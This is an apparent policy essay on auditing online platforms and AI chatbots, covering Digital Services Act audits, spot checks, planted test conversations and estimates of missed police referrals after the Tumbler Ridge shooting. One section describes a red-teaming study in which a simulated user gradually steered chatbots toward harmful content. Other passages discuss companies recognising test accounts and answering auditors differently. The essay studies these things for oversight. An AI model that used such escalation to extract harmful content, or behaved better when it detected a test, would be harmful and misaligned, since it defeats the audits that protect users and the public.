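The overall opinions are a poor guide to how well a service did. In the second round, 19 of 23 services received negative overall opinions, although auditors found only 6% of obligations breached. X's auditor gave no negative opinions on individual obligations but gave a negative overall opinion because the Commission had so many open investigations into the company. The auditor for Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion for the same reason.

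The year-on-year improvement is also hard to interpret. KPMG traces many first-round failures to missing controls, incomplete records and immature processes, so a company could improve its results considerably by documenting what it already did. Wikipedia went from no negative conclusions to the highest share of any service, which may reflect stricter auditing as much as any change at Wikipedia.

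Platforms did worst on the duty to notify users promptly of decisions on content they reported and to tell them how to appeal. Auditors reached a negative conclusion on this duty for 43% of platforms in the second round, up from 15% in the first. On the duty to reduce systemic risks, they gave 30% of platforms a positive conclusion, 43% a positive one with comments and 9% a negative one. They reached no conclusion for the remaining 17%.

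Article 18 is the part of the act that most closely matches the decision OpenAI faced before the Tumbler Ridge attack. It requires a platform to notify the authorities promptly when it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. In the second round of audits, 81% of platforms got a positive conclusion on this duty and 5% got a negative one. But auditors found significant delays in passing cases on, and sorting cases by hand slowed some platforms further. They also found keyword lists too narrow to catch some threats. The duty begins only when a platform becomes aware of such information, so a platform might comply while missing many threats.

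*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reviewed the documents published by December 1, 2026, when the third round was still incomplete. That round has a wider scope than the first two. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* lists as additions a code of conduct on disinformation, rules on researchers' access to data, and new guidelines on protecting minors, which auditors may use to challenge a company's benchmarks.

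### One obligation from test to conclusion

EY's first-round audit of YouTube shows how an auditor can check a company's risk assessment without assessing the risks itself. Holznagel describes several of its steps. EY inspected the criteria and thresholds that YouTube used to score the probability and severity of each risk, and YouTube's reasons for the scores. It compared the documentation and code of the recommender system, which chooses the videos that users see, with YouTube's public description of the system's main parameters, and found that they matched. It also read YouTube's reasoning about deliberate manipulation of the service, and concluded from it that YouTube had appropriately identified and assessed how such manipulation affects its risks.

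Each step produced some evidence, but almost all of it concerned YouTube's procedure. Suppose YouTube had rated the risk of recommending self-harm videos to teenagers as low. EY could have confirmed that staff used the scoring scale correctly and recorded their reasons. To check whether the rating was right, it would have needed to analyse what YouTube recommended to teenagers or set up test accounts and watch what they were shown. Holznagel infers from the report's wording that EY did not itself judge whether YouTube's ratings were right.

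EY also declined to give any opinion or assurance on how YouTube designed, ran or monitored its algorithms. It explained that algorithms may not work consistently as intended and may reproduce their programmers' biases. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports. Some caution is reasonable, because no auditor can vouch for every output of a recommender system. But many of the risks that YouTube has to assess come from its recommender system. If EY could give no assurance about how that system works, readers can't rely much on its assurance about YouTube's assessment of those risks.

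FTI Consulting was more willing to judge, reporting that it had not seen evidence that X conducted its risk assessments in a "robust and effective way". More recently it has audited Pornhub, which refuses to verify the age of every visitor, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Scott and Jahangir report that FTI rejected that argument and, for the second year in a row, found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors. Pornhub still refuses, and only the Commission can force it to change, since auditors can only make recommendations.

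### Why auditors declined to conclude

In the first round, auditors declined to reach a conclusion on several obligations at nine of the 19 services. EY declined on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG on six for TikTok. Both sets included the duties to assess systemic risks, reduce them and protect minors, which are among the most important in the act.

Auditors declined to give opinions mainly because the Commission was already investigating. EY wrote that it did not have enough evidence to form an opinion, because the investigation might produce significant contrary evidence. The European Contact Group set out the consequences of such investigations in a paper, and KPMG found that auditors' disclaimers followed it. The group also gave the audit firms a model report.

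Holznagel replies that the act contains no exemption for duties under investigation, and that these duties most need auditing. EY said that Meta had cooperated fully. The act lets an auditor explain why it could not audit something, which gives the firms' position some support. But the possibility of unseen evidence is a much better reason for withholding a positive conclusion than a negative one. If an auditor finds that a platform ignored half the reports in a sample, the Commission's files are unlikely to change that finding. FTI audited X's risk assessment while the Commission was investigating the same duties, and reported what it found.

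Auditors could at least publish their tests and results for these duties without giving a conclusion. Otherwise this information may be missing for years. The Commission opened its proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and was still issuing preliminary findings in December 2026.

### Companies' own definitions and data

The act uses words like "promptly" and "frequently" that need interpretation. In its Facebook report, EY mostly copied the text of the law as its criterion and added Meta's own definition where one existed. Meta defined "timely" handling of complaints as within 72 hours. It defined "frequently" posting clearly illegal content as doing so seven times in a year, after which it applied a 24-hour geographic block. It also defined "promptly" in the duty to alert the police. Holznagel found no case in which EY called one of Meta's definitions inadequate. EY and Meta had agreed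 in their contract that EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation.

The auditors' defence is stronger than Holznagel allows. The European Commission's regulation requires auditors to base their criteria on the company's benchmarks. If a company meets its benchmark but the auditor has remarks about the benchmark itself, the conclusion should be "positive with comments". A platform that gives itself 72 hours for something it ought to do in 24 can therefore pass. Holznagel argues that Article 37 requires compliance with the act, not with the company's reading of it, and that may well be legally correct. But a cautious auditor will follow the more detailed text, so the Commission would do better to change the regulation or publish its own benchmarks.

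It has done something like this for children's safety. Its July 2025 guidelines say, for example, that asking users to state their own age is not enough. According to Scott and Jahangir, most companies now compare their child-protection measures with the guidelines, which they did not do the year before. Other duties still lack a common standard. In *DSA Audits*, Annabell compared eight reports on how platforms let influencers label paid posts, and found that auditors measured different things and defined compliance differently. KPMG likewise complains that many companies' benchmarks were ambiguous or hard to test.

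Auditors also relied heavily on what companies showed them. To check that Facebook confirms receipt of users' reports, EY inspected "a submission" and saw that Facebook had sent a confirmation automatically. EY didn't report whether it tried different devices, languages or types of report. Holznagel found no sign that auditors had sent platforms large numbers of reports to see how they responded.

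The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not depend on profiling the user. Facebook offered one, but campaign groups complained that the app did not keep the setting. A tester could have noticed this by choosing the feed, closing the app and reopening it, but EY's audit report did not mention the problem.

### What the Commission found later

The Commission has since reached its own findings on several audited services. Some are preliminary, so the company can still reply and the Commission may revise them.

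On December 3, 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to assess and reduce the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), millions of these advertisements had appeared billions of times in the EU, and the risk had stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual risk assessments. In the first round of audits, EY had declined to conclude on these same duties for Facebook, and on several provisions about reporting illegal content and handling complaints. Meta settled a case in this area in November 2026, avoiding a fine by promising that users could report illegal content in two clicks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting*).

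TikTok's case is similar. In the first round of audits, KPMG reached no conclusion on TikTok's systemic risks and gave no assurance on its algorithms. In November 2026 the European Commission (2026) announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had breached the act. That month it told TikTok to change its main feed over a "rabbit hole effect", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

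In these cases the auditors had mostly left the question open, so the Commission did not contradict them. It came closer to doing so with X. X's second audit covered the period up to June 30, 2025 and included no negative opinion on any single obligation. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its public archive of advertisements lacked essential data and was hard to access. X's auditor had either passed the archive or given no opinion on it, so readers of the audit did not learn that X was breaking the rules.

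Stripchat, a pornographic webcam site, was the only service to receive a fully positive overall opinion in the second round. The Commission had opened an investigation in May 2025 into how well the site protected minors. An investigation does not establish a breach, but it is odd that one auditor gave no opinion on Facebook because of an investigation while another gave Stripchat a fully positive opinion despite one.

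The Commission also seems to consider whether platforms' safety systems work in practice. It fined AliExpress, a Chinese online marketplace, €550 million over illegal, unsafe and counterfeit products. The failings that datalawgy quotes in *DSA tracker #10* include a system for detecting illegal products that did not work properly, and product checks that sellers could easily get round by listing an item in the wrong category. An auditor who read AliExpress's procedures might find nothing wrong with them, but would discover the second failing by listing a few banned products in the wrong category.

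### The privacy assessments of Facebook

In 2011 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused Facebook of deceiving users about their privacy. A settlement that became final in August 2012 required Facebook to run a privacy programme and have an independent professional assess it every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired PwC, another of the Big Four accounting firms.

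In its report for February 2015 to February 2017, PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working well enough to give reasonable assurance that they protected users' information. During that period, in December 2015, the *Guardian* reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, was using data taken from Facebook users without their knowledge. A researcher had obtained the data through a personality quiz that collected information about the people who took it and their friends. Facebook later estimated that this affected up to 87 million people. The quiz collected most of the data in 2014, during the previous assessment period, for which PwC had also reached a favourable conclusion.

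PwC's conclusion may have been correct for the controls it tested. The 2012 order required an assessment of whether Facebook's privacy controls were operating effectively, and PwC tested the controls that Facebook's management had described. Facebook had rules against developers passing on users' data, but it had much less ability to discover when a developer had broken them or to get the data back.

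In July 2019, the FTC announced a $5 billion penalty against Facebook and a new order, which took effect in 2020. Assessments still take place every two years, but the FTC must now approve the assessor, and only an independent privacy committee of Facebook's board can remove it. The assessor must do its own sampling and testing and may not rely primarily on what managers assert. Facebook must also tell the FTC within 30 days of confirming that someone misused the data of 500 or more users. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, must personally certify compliance and can be penalized for a false statement.

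The new rules seem to have made a difference. In May 2023 the FTC proposed further restrictions on the company, citing several gaps and weaknesses that the assessor had found in its privacy programme. These findings may reflect the new requirement that the assessor check for itself, rather than a decline in the company's privacy protection since 2017.

### ChatGPT's first audit

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT is the first AI assistant that the act covers in its own right. The act covers the chatbot Grok as part of X, which the Commission had already designated.

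OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with its obligations under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). Audits must take place at least once a year, so the first should be complete by about January 2028, though the public may not see it until that spring. It will have to cover OpenAI's assessment of systemic risks and its measures against them. These risks include illegal content and effects on minors, users' physical and mental well-being, elections and public security. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) says the audit will also cover transparency reports, researchers' access to data and a public archive of the advertisements that OpenAI has begun to sell in Europe.

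It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the auditor will examine. The Commission treats it as a "hybrid service", which counts as a search engine because it can search the web. OpenAI reports 159.1 million users of the search function in the EU, but many conversations don't involve a search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could still count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI must assess. If the Commission disagrees, the auditor might examine how ChatGPT chooses and cites news sites but not how it responds to a user planning an attack.

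The duty to alert the police, set out in Article 18, may also fall outside the audit. It applies to services that host users' content, and in the second round auditors seem to have applied it to the 21 platforms but not to the two search engines. OpenAI would still have to consider public security in its risk assessment, so an auditor could ask how the company handles violent users. But the auditor would be judging a broad assessment that OpenAI wrote itself, and auditors have been more reluctant to reach firm conclusions on risk assessments than on any other part of the act.

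## Spot checks and test conversations

A spot check is an inspection or test whose time and target the company does not know in advance. With notice, a company can put extra reviewers on the queue for violent chats, clear the backlog and remind staff of the rules. A spot check therefore lets the auditor see something closer to how the company normally works.

Food inspections provide some of the best evidence that surprise matters. In May 2020, pandemic rules in Maricopa County, Arizona, moved inspections of kitchens in places like hospitals and nursing homes to video calls booked in advance. Makofske (2024), in *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence*, tracked five violations that inspectors could test for either by video or in person. Video inspections found 53% fewer of them, and the drop disappeared when in-person inspections resumed. The first in-person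 visits after the video inspections also found 28% more violations of all kinds than the average before the change, so the kitchens had probably become less careful, as well as better prepared for the scheduled calls.

The effect was smaller in Los Angeles, where inspectors often visit several food businesses in one building on the same day, so all but the first have warning. *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance* (Makofske, 2018) reports that inspectors found 16.3% more of the most serious violations on days when they visited only one business in a building.

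A Danish trial, however, found that unannounced hospital inspections were no better than announced ones at detecting quality problems, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety*. Surprise probably helps most with things an organisation can change quickly, such as the number of reviewers on shift. It should matter less for dated test logs, which are hard to rewrite even with a month's notice.

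Spot checks can also find failures sooner. Suppose the software that flags violent chats breaks on a random day, and any check would reveal the fault. An annual check would find it six months later on average. Four evenly spaced checks would cut the average wait to a month and a half, but the company would soon learn the dates. If the auditor picked a random day in each quarter, the average wait would be only about a week longer. The company could still relax after an early visit, because the next one would not come until the following quarter.

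*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) analyses this trade-off mathematically. Regular reviews suit a regulator who mainly wants information, and random inspections suit one who mainly wants to give the firm a reason to behave well. An auditor of AI companies wants both, which is a good argument for keeping the annual audit and adding spot checks.

### Three forms of spot check

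In an *unannounced inspection*, the auditor looks at records and watches staff at work. For example, the auditor might ask at 2 a.m. on a Sunday to see the review queue, read the last 30 closed cases and ask a reviewer to explain one. Many reviewers may work from home or for a contractor abroad, so the auditor may need a live view of their screens. For catastrophic risks, the auditor could ask for the approval record of a model released the day before. Australia requires short-notice assessments of hospitals, which can mean 48 hours' warning. That is probably too long for a review queue, because a company could find extra staff in less time.

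In a *back-check*, a second auditor repeats a random sample of the first auditor's work. If the first auditor judged 100 flagged chats, the second might judge 20 of them without seeing the earlier answers. If the first auditor had invented five of the 100 results, the sample would have about a 68% chance of including at least one of them. With ten invented results, the chance rises to about 90%. Honest auditors will sometimes disagree about a borderline chat, so one mismatch proves little, but a series of mismatches that all favour the company is much more suspicious.

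In a *planted test conversation*, the auditor poses as a user to see whether the live system detects the danger and escalates it to the staff who decide whether to alert the police. The auditor writes a scenario, decides what should happen under the company's rules, and holds the conversation from an ordinary-looking account. The auditor then checks the company's logs to see whether the software flagged the chat, how long the chat waited for a reviewer, and what the reviewer decided. Some planted chats should be harmless, such as a novelist's questions about a murder scene, because otherwise a system that flagged everything would get a perfect score.

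Medicine has used a similar method for years, sending trained actors to clinics as patients. *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback* (Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues, 2020) used them because medical records don't always show meaningful differences in how doctors perform. Of the 64 clinicians and other providers approached in New Jersey, 59 volunteered. In *Unannounced standardized patients* (Zabar, Hanley and colleagues, 2014), the actors scored the medical assistants and how easily patients could find their way around the clinic, as well as the doctors. A planted chat can likewise test the software, the queue and the reviewer together.

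The main advantage of planted chats is that the auditor knows how many dangerous cases there were. Reading a sample of the cases that a company chose not to report can reveal bad decisions, but only about chats that the company noticed. If the auditor plants 60 chats that deserve escalation and the company escalates 45, it has caught 75%. With so few chats, the true rate for chats of that kind could plausibly be between 63% and 84%. The rate could also be quite different for real users, who may write in slang or spread a threat over several weeks.

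### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence that checking auditors can make them more honest comes from factories in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to hire an auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and reports to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that tested whether different rules would make the auditors' reports more truthful.

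The sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, mostly textile factories. The researchers randomly put 233 of them in a treatment group and left the other 240 under the existing rules. They made four changes for the treatment group:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, so plants could no longer choose a lenient one.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees (about $900) per audit in the first year. Plants in the other group reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, less than a proper audit usually cost.
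- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew about the 20% chance, but the visits were unannounced and typically came about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, the researchers linked pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also made unannounced visits, or back-checks, to plants in the control group. Under the old system, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The results were especially bad for dust and soot, where auditors reported 93% of control plants as within the limit, while the back-checks found 59% of readings above it. Plants knew the audit dates, so some may have run cleaner on those days. But the auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the limit, and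 the back-checks showed no such cluster.

In the treatment group, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit, a fall of 23 percentage points. Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, and they reported more pollution at the treatment plants, so better auditors joining the new scheme can't be the only reason for the improvement.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group than in the control group. Water pollution accounted for most of the difference, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the estimated fall came from a few very dirty control plants. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

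The experiment cannot show how much of this improvement came from the back-checks, because every plant in the treatment group was also assigned an auditor, who was paid centrally. Isolating the effect of the back-checks would have required another group of plants with only that change, and the sample was too small for that. The changes may also depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, they could keep hiring lenient ones despite the back-checks. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings.

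Two comparisons, neither of them randomised, give some clues about the separate effects. Reported pollution jumped in the treatment group when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay helped. Duflo and colleagues also found tentative signs that auditors reported more accurately at control plants after a recent back-check at one of their clients.

Back-checks might work better at an AI company in one respect, because a second auditor can read exactly the same chat log as the first, whereas pollution changes from day to day. But deciding whether a threat deserved a call to the police takes more judgement than measuring smoke. Large audit firms also have more reputation to lose than the small ones in Gujarat, so they may already be more honest and have less room to improve.

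### When cheating stops paying

Inspections discourage cheating only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain. Let *i* be the chance of an inspection, *d* the chance that an inspection detects the cheating, *F* the penalty and *G* the gain. Cheating doesn't pay if

*i* × *d* × *F* > *G*.

Suppose a company would gain $20 million by skipping a safety test and releasing a model early. It faces a 25% chance of inspection, and an inspection has a 50% chance of revealing the missing test. The chance of getting caught is therefore 12.5%, so the penalty must be above $160 million to deter the company. With California's maximum penalty of $1 million, the same inspections would deter only cheating that gained less than $125,000.

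A regulator could instead improve the inspections. Doubling the chance of inspection to 50% would halve the necessary penalty to $80 million, and raising the chance of detection to 80% would cut it to $100 million. Advance notice would raise the necessary penalty, to more than about $340 million if it reduced detection by 53%, as in Maricopa County.

The plants in Gujarat behaved roughly as this formula predicts. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. Most of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, presumably because plants slightly over it were unlikely to face serious penalties even if an auditor reported them honestly.

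The formula leaves out several things. A company may care more about bad publicity than about a fine, and its managers may badly misjudge the chance of getting caught. The company can also spend money on hiding violations, and a larger fine gives it more reason to do so, as well as more reason to comply. *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* (Dechenaux and Samuel, 2016) includes concealment in its model. *Announced or Surprise Inspections and Oligopoly Competition* (Dechenaux and Samuel, 2019) found that surprise inspections of competing firms don't always produce more compliance than announced ones.

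### A test of four chatbots from outside

Outsiders can test some safeguards without the company's help. In May and June 2026, researchers at McGill University tried to get harmful content from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) based its tests on the seven harms named in Bill C-34, a Canadian online safety bill. The researchers left out child sexual abuse material for legal and ethical reasons and tested the other six: intimate images shared or made without consent, bullying of children, encouraging children to harm themselves, hatred, incitement to violence, and terrorism.

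The researchers wrote ten harmful goals, such as getting a plan for an attack on a school, and tested each up to three times in English and three times in French. An AI model played the user. It began with a harmless question and moved towards the goal over at most 20 messages. A second model, from a company whose products were not in the test, scored every reply. An attack succeeded if the chatbot did not refuse and its reply scored at least four out of five for both persuasiveness and detail.

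The researchers tested the consumer apps and, for all but Meta AI, the API that developers use to build products with the same company's models. Each figure in the table comes from 60 conversations.

| Product | Successful attacks, consumer app | Successful attacks, developer interface |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 67% | 62% |
| ChatGPT | 38% | 62% |
| Claude | 7% | 2% |
| Meta AI | 5% | Not tested |

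Of the 420 attacks, 145 (35%) succeeded. The differences between companies are too large to be chance, but some have more than one possible explanation. ChatGPT's app did better than its developer interface, but the app mostly ran a smaller model, so its extra safeguards may not be the reason. Meta AI blocked 87% of conversations outright, often at the harmless opening question. The researchers did not measure how often any product refused reasonable requests, so a chatbot that refused everything would have ranked first.

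In 27% of cases, repeated attempts at the same goal gave different verdicts, so passing once is weak evidence that a product is safe. Google also updated Gemini during the study, and the researchers repeated the tests of its developer interface. The overall success rate of attacks barely changed, from 58% to 62%, but successful self-harm attacks fell from 10 of 12 to 4 of 12, and successful bullying attacks rose from 1 of 6 to 6 of 6. Auditors would miss changes like these if they tested only once a year or looked only at the overall success rate.

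Testing more often need not cost much. Steel and colleagues spent about $42 on access to models, excluding staff and computing costs.

The samples for each type of harm were small, and the simulated user was more determined to get round the safeguards than a typical user would be. The apps could also remember earlier chats, so one test might have affected the next. Companies have released newer models since June, and the percentages may not apply to them.

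The study's biggest limitation for trust and safety is that it measured refusals but not escalation. One chatbot might refuse to help plan a shooting without anyone at the company learning of the request, while another might give a harmful answer but also alert a reviewer, who calls the police. An outside tester would find it hard to tell the two companies' responses to the danger apart. Meta AI sometimes locked an account for 24 hours, but that did not show whether a person had read the chat. An auditor needs the company's logs to measure escalation.

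### Running planted conversations safely

The company may recognise the test accounts and treat them more carefully than real ones. Research on whether AI models discriminate has examined this problem. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) lists answering an auditor's queries differently from normal traffic as a known way to cheat. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) reports that altering a few answers may be enough to cheat.

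An auditor can look for this by repeating some of the tests from accounts that the company cannot connect to the audit. Suppose the company gave special treatment to *m* of *n* test chats, the auditor repeats *k* chats chosen at random, and each repeat has a chance *q* of exposing any special treatment. The chance of catching the company at least once is

1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

If the company treated 20 of 200 chats specially, and the auditor repeated 30 of the 200 with an 80% chance of exposing each specially treated chat among them, the auditor would detect the special treatment about 92% of the time. In practice, a different answer may be due to chance, as the McGill results show, so the auditor should look for a consistent difference between the two sets of accounts.

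Auditors should try to keep the company from recognizing their tests. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) points out that cheating is easier when a platform sees all the test queries before it has to answer. The auditor should therefore spread the tests over months, with different people running the accounts and using them for ordinary tasks between tests. Afterwards, the auditor can ask reviewers to pick out the tests from a mix of test and ordinary cases. If they do much better than chance, the results probably make the company's safety systems look better than they are.

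A successful test could also send real police officers to look for a person who doesn't exist. To prevent this, the auditor could give a sealed list of test accounts to a small team that handles the last step before a report leaves the company. Reviewers would make their decision as usual, and the team would stop any report about a test account and record that it would have gone out. The team must not tell reviewers which accounts are on the list. It should confirm every match by hand, because stopping a genuine warning would be far worse than sending a false one.

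As a second safeguard, the police unit that receives such reports could call a telephone number, staffed at all hours, to check whether a case is a test. The scenarios should never name a real person, school or address. The auditor should also limit the number of tests so that they don't delay the review of real threats.

Finally, a company's terms of use may forbid the tests. Steel and colleagues say they reused accounts because creating thousands of throwaway ones would have risked breaking the platforms' terms. They accepted that earlier chats might affect later ones. An auditor working under contract can get written permission in advance. This permission should cover the whole year and not require the auditor to disclose the dates, topics or accounts, so that the tests remain a surprise.

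Researchers without a contract need a safe harbour, a promise that the company will not sue them or close their accounts if they follow published rules. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites an earlier proposal for a safe harbour covering AI evaluation and red-teaming. The rules should require researchers to report dangerous weaknesses privately first and to stop if a test might harm a real person. The rules should not let the company approve each test beforehand, since it could then refuse the ones it expected to fail.

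## Reviewing the dangerous cases a company did not report

An auditor has to read past cases to learn how a company handled real users, because planted conversations only show how it handles invented ones. The most revealing cases are those that the company's software flagged or its staff reviewed, but that never led to a referral. A referral is a report to the police or another authority about a user who may harm someone.

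### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025 Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. OpenAI's software flagged the conversations several times, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*. About a dozen employees discussed alerting the Canadian police, but managers decided against it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, a summary of reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI closed the account.

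OpenAI had a stricter test for referring a user to the police than for banning one. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that the account had broken the usage policy, which was enough for a ban. But staff had not found the "credible and imminent planning" required for a referral.

On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself (The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026)). She also wounded 25 people. She had opened a second ChatGPT account after the ban. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but the company discovered her second account only after her name became public.

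By the time of the letter, OpenAI had loosened its referral rule, and O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the June 2025 account if it found it today. She dated the work on the new criteria to "several months ago". If the new rule was in force before the attack, reviewing old cases might have identified the account in time. A company that changes its rule should therefore review recent cases decided under the old one.

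After the mass shooting in British Columbia, ministers threatened to legislate unless OpenAI made changes (Osman 2026, *Feds threaten legislation unless OpenAI makes changes following B.C. killings*). On March 4, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed to apply the new standards to cases the company had already flagged and to report any missed ones to the RCMP, Canada's national police (Global News 2026, *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting*). Solomon wanted the company to review every message it had flagged in the past year. OpenAI would not comment on that request, but Solomon said Altman had told him the work was under way (Osman 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).

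The weakness of this promise is that OpenAI would be checking its own decisions. Canada's AI safety institute, a government body, had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" by April and was writing a report, according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). Protocols show only how staff are supposed to decide, so the institute would also have to read cases to find out how they actually did.

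Other authorities have struggled to get the details of this case. In October OpenAI challenged an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents about it, according to another Canadian Press report, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). A federal judge in California is hearing lawsuits by victims, their families and the province. On December 3 the judge ordered Van Rootselaar's chats to be released on December 8, except for those about weapons and explosives. The public will then be able to judge this unreported case, but still won't know how many others are like it.

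### OpenAI's referral rule

OpenAI's April post *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the newer rule. The company notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user has not named a target, a weapon or a time. Experts in mental health and behaviour help staff with difficult cases.

An auditor could not apply this rule from the post alone, because the post does not define "imminent" and OpenAI does not publish the "structured criteria" that its investigators use to rate a risk. Most people would not call an attack eight months away imminent, yet OpenAI says it would now refer the June 2025 account. Either staff now read the word loosely, or something in the chats suggested that an attack might come sooner. The auditor would need the internal criteria, and preferably a set of decided cases that show which accounts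 the company refers and which it does not.

The company's own rule matters because the law often leaves the decision to the company. Canadian privacy law allows companies to disclose personal information if they believe there is a risk of significant harm, but does not require them to, according to Q107's *OpenAI's handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions*.

The rule also works badly for some dangers. Hundreds of users have reportedly asked ChatGPT since the summer of 2025 how to make poisons or biological weapons (The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*). OpenAI suspended accounts but did not notify the authorities, according to OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents. Many of these users may only have been curious.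 But someone who seriously intended to make such a weapon might need months, so even a real threat might never look imminent. An auditor reading these cases might find that staff had followed the rule correctly but that the rule was wrong for this kind of danger.

### Where cases get lost

OpenAI's April post describes a chain of decisions, and each step should pass on far fewer cases than it receives:

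all chats → automated flags → human review → in-depth investigation → referral to the police

Staff can dismiss a case or ban the user without escalating the case further. At every step, a real threat can be missed or a harmless user wrongly flagged.

| Step | How a real threat gets lost | How a harmless user gets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Automated flags | The user writes in slang, or spreads a plan over many chats | The software reacts to a crime novel |
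| Human review | The reviewer reads one message without the rest of the conversation | The reviewer takes an angry joke literally |
| In-depth investigation | The investigator thinks the danger is real but not imminent | The investigator knows nothing about the user's life and assumes the worst |
| Referral | The report arrives late or goes to the wrong police force | The report leaves out messages that would have reassured the police |

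Software flagged Van Rootselaar's first account and staff took the alert seriously, but OpenAI decided not to refer the case. OpenAI then failed to notice that the banned user had come back with a second account. An auditor reading unreported cases could have found the first error but not the second, because the second account had probably left no case to read.

A company can fail to report nearly half of real threats even when each team's own results look respectable. If the software flags 80% of real threats, reviewers pass on 80% of those, and investigators refer 80% of what reaches them, the police hear about only 51%.

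A count of referrals doesn't show how many dangerous cases a company failed to report, because the count would be the same whether it missed none or a thousand. OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, but Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline.

### Estimating the misses

Suppose a company's staff review 10,000 cases in a year and refer 200 to the police. An auditor reads all 200 referrals and agrees with 180. The auditor also reads a random sample of 1,000 of the 9,800 unreported cases and finds 10 that staff should have referred under the company's rule.

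The *elusion rate* is the share of unreported cases that deserved a referral. Here it is 10 in 1,000, or 1%, which implies about 98 missed cases among the 9,800. The *miss rate* is the share of all cases deserving a referral that the company did not refer:

98 / (98 + 180) ≈ 35%.

The company could truthfully announce that 99% of its decisions not to call the police were correct, even though it had failed to report about a third of the people it should have reported.

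Both figures are uncertain because another sample of 1,000 might have contained six such cases, or fifteen. The 95% confidence interval for the elusion rate, the range of true values reasonably compatible with this sample, is about 0.5% to 1.8%. This corresponds to about 47 to 179 missed cases and a miss rate of 21% to 50%. The auditor can be fairly confident that the company has a problem, but can't tell whether it missed a fifth of the cases or half of them.

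The elusion rate is also easy to manipulate. If the company lowered its threshold for opening a case and added 90,000 trivial cases to the unreported ones, the elusion rate would fall from 1% to about 0.1%, but the company would still have missed the same 98 people and the miss rate would stay at 35%. An auditor should therefore publish the miss rate, or at least the estimated number of missed cases, alongside the elusion rate.

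Lawyers have used elusion tests for years. In a large lawsuit, one side may have to search millions of emails and hand over the relevant ones. Software sets most of them aside as irrelevant, and lawyers read a random sample of the discarded emails to estimate how many relevant ones the search missed. The result can mislead them in the same way, because very few of the discarded emails may be relevant even when the search missed a large share of the relevant ones. But courts generally expect a reasonable search, not a perfect one, and a missed email rarely leads to a death, so an elusion rate that is tolerable for emails may be much too high for threats of murder.

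### What a clean sample proves

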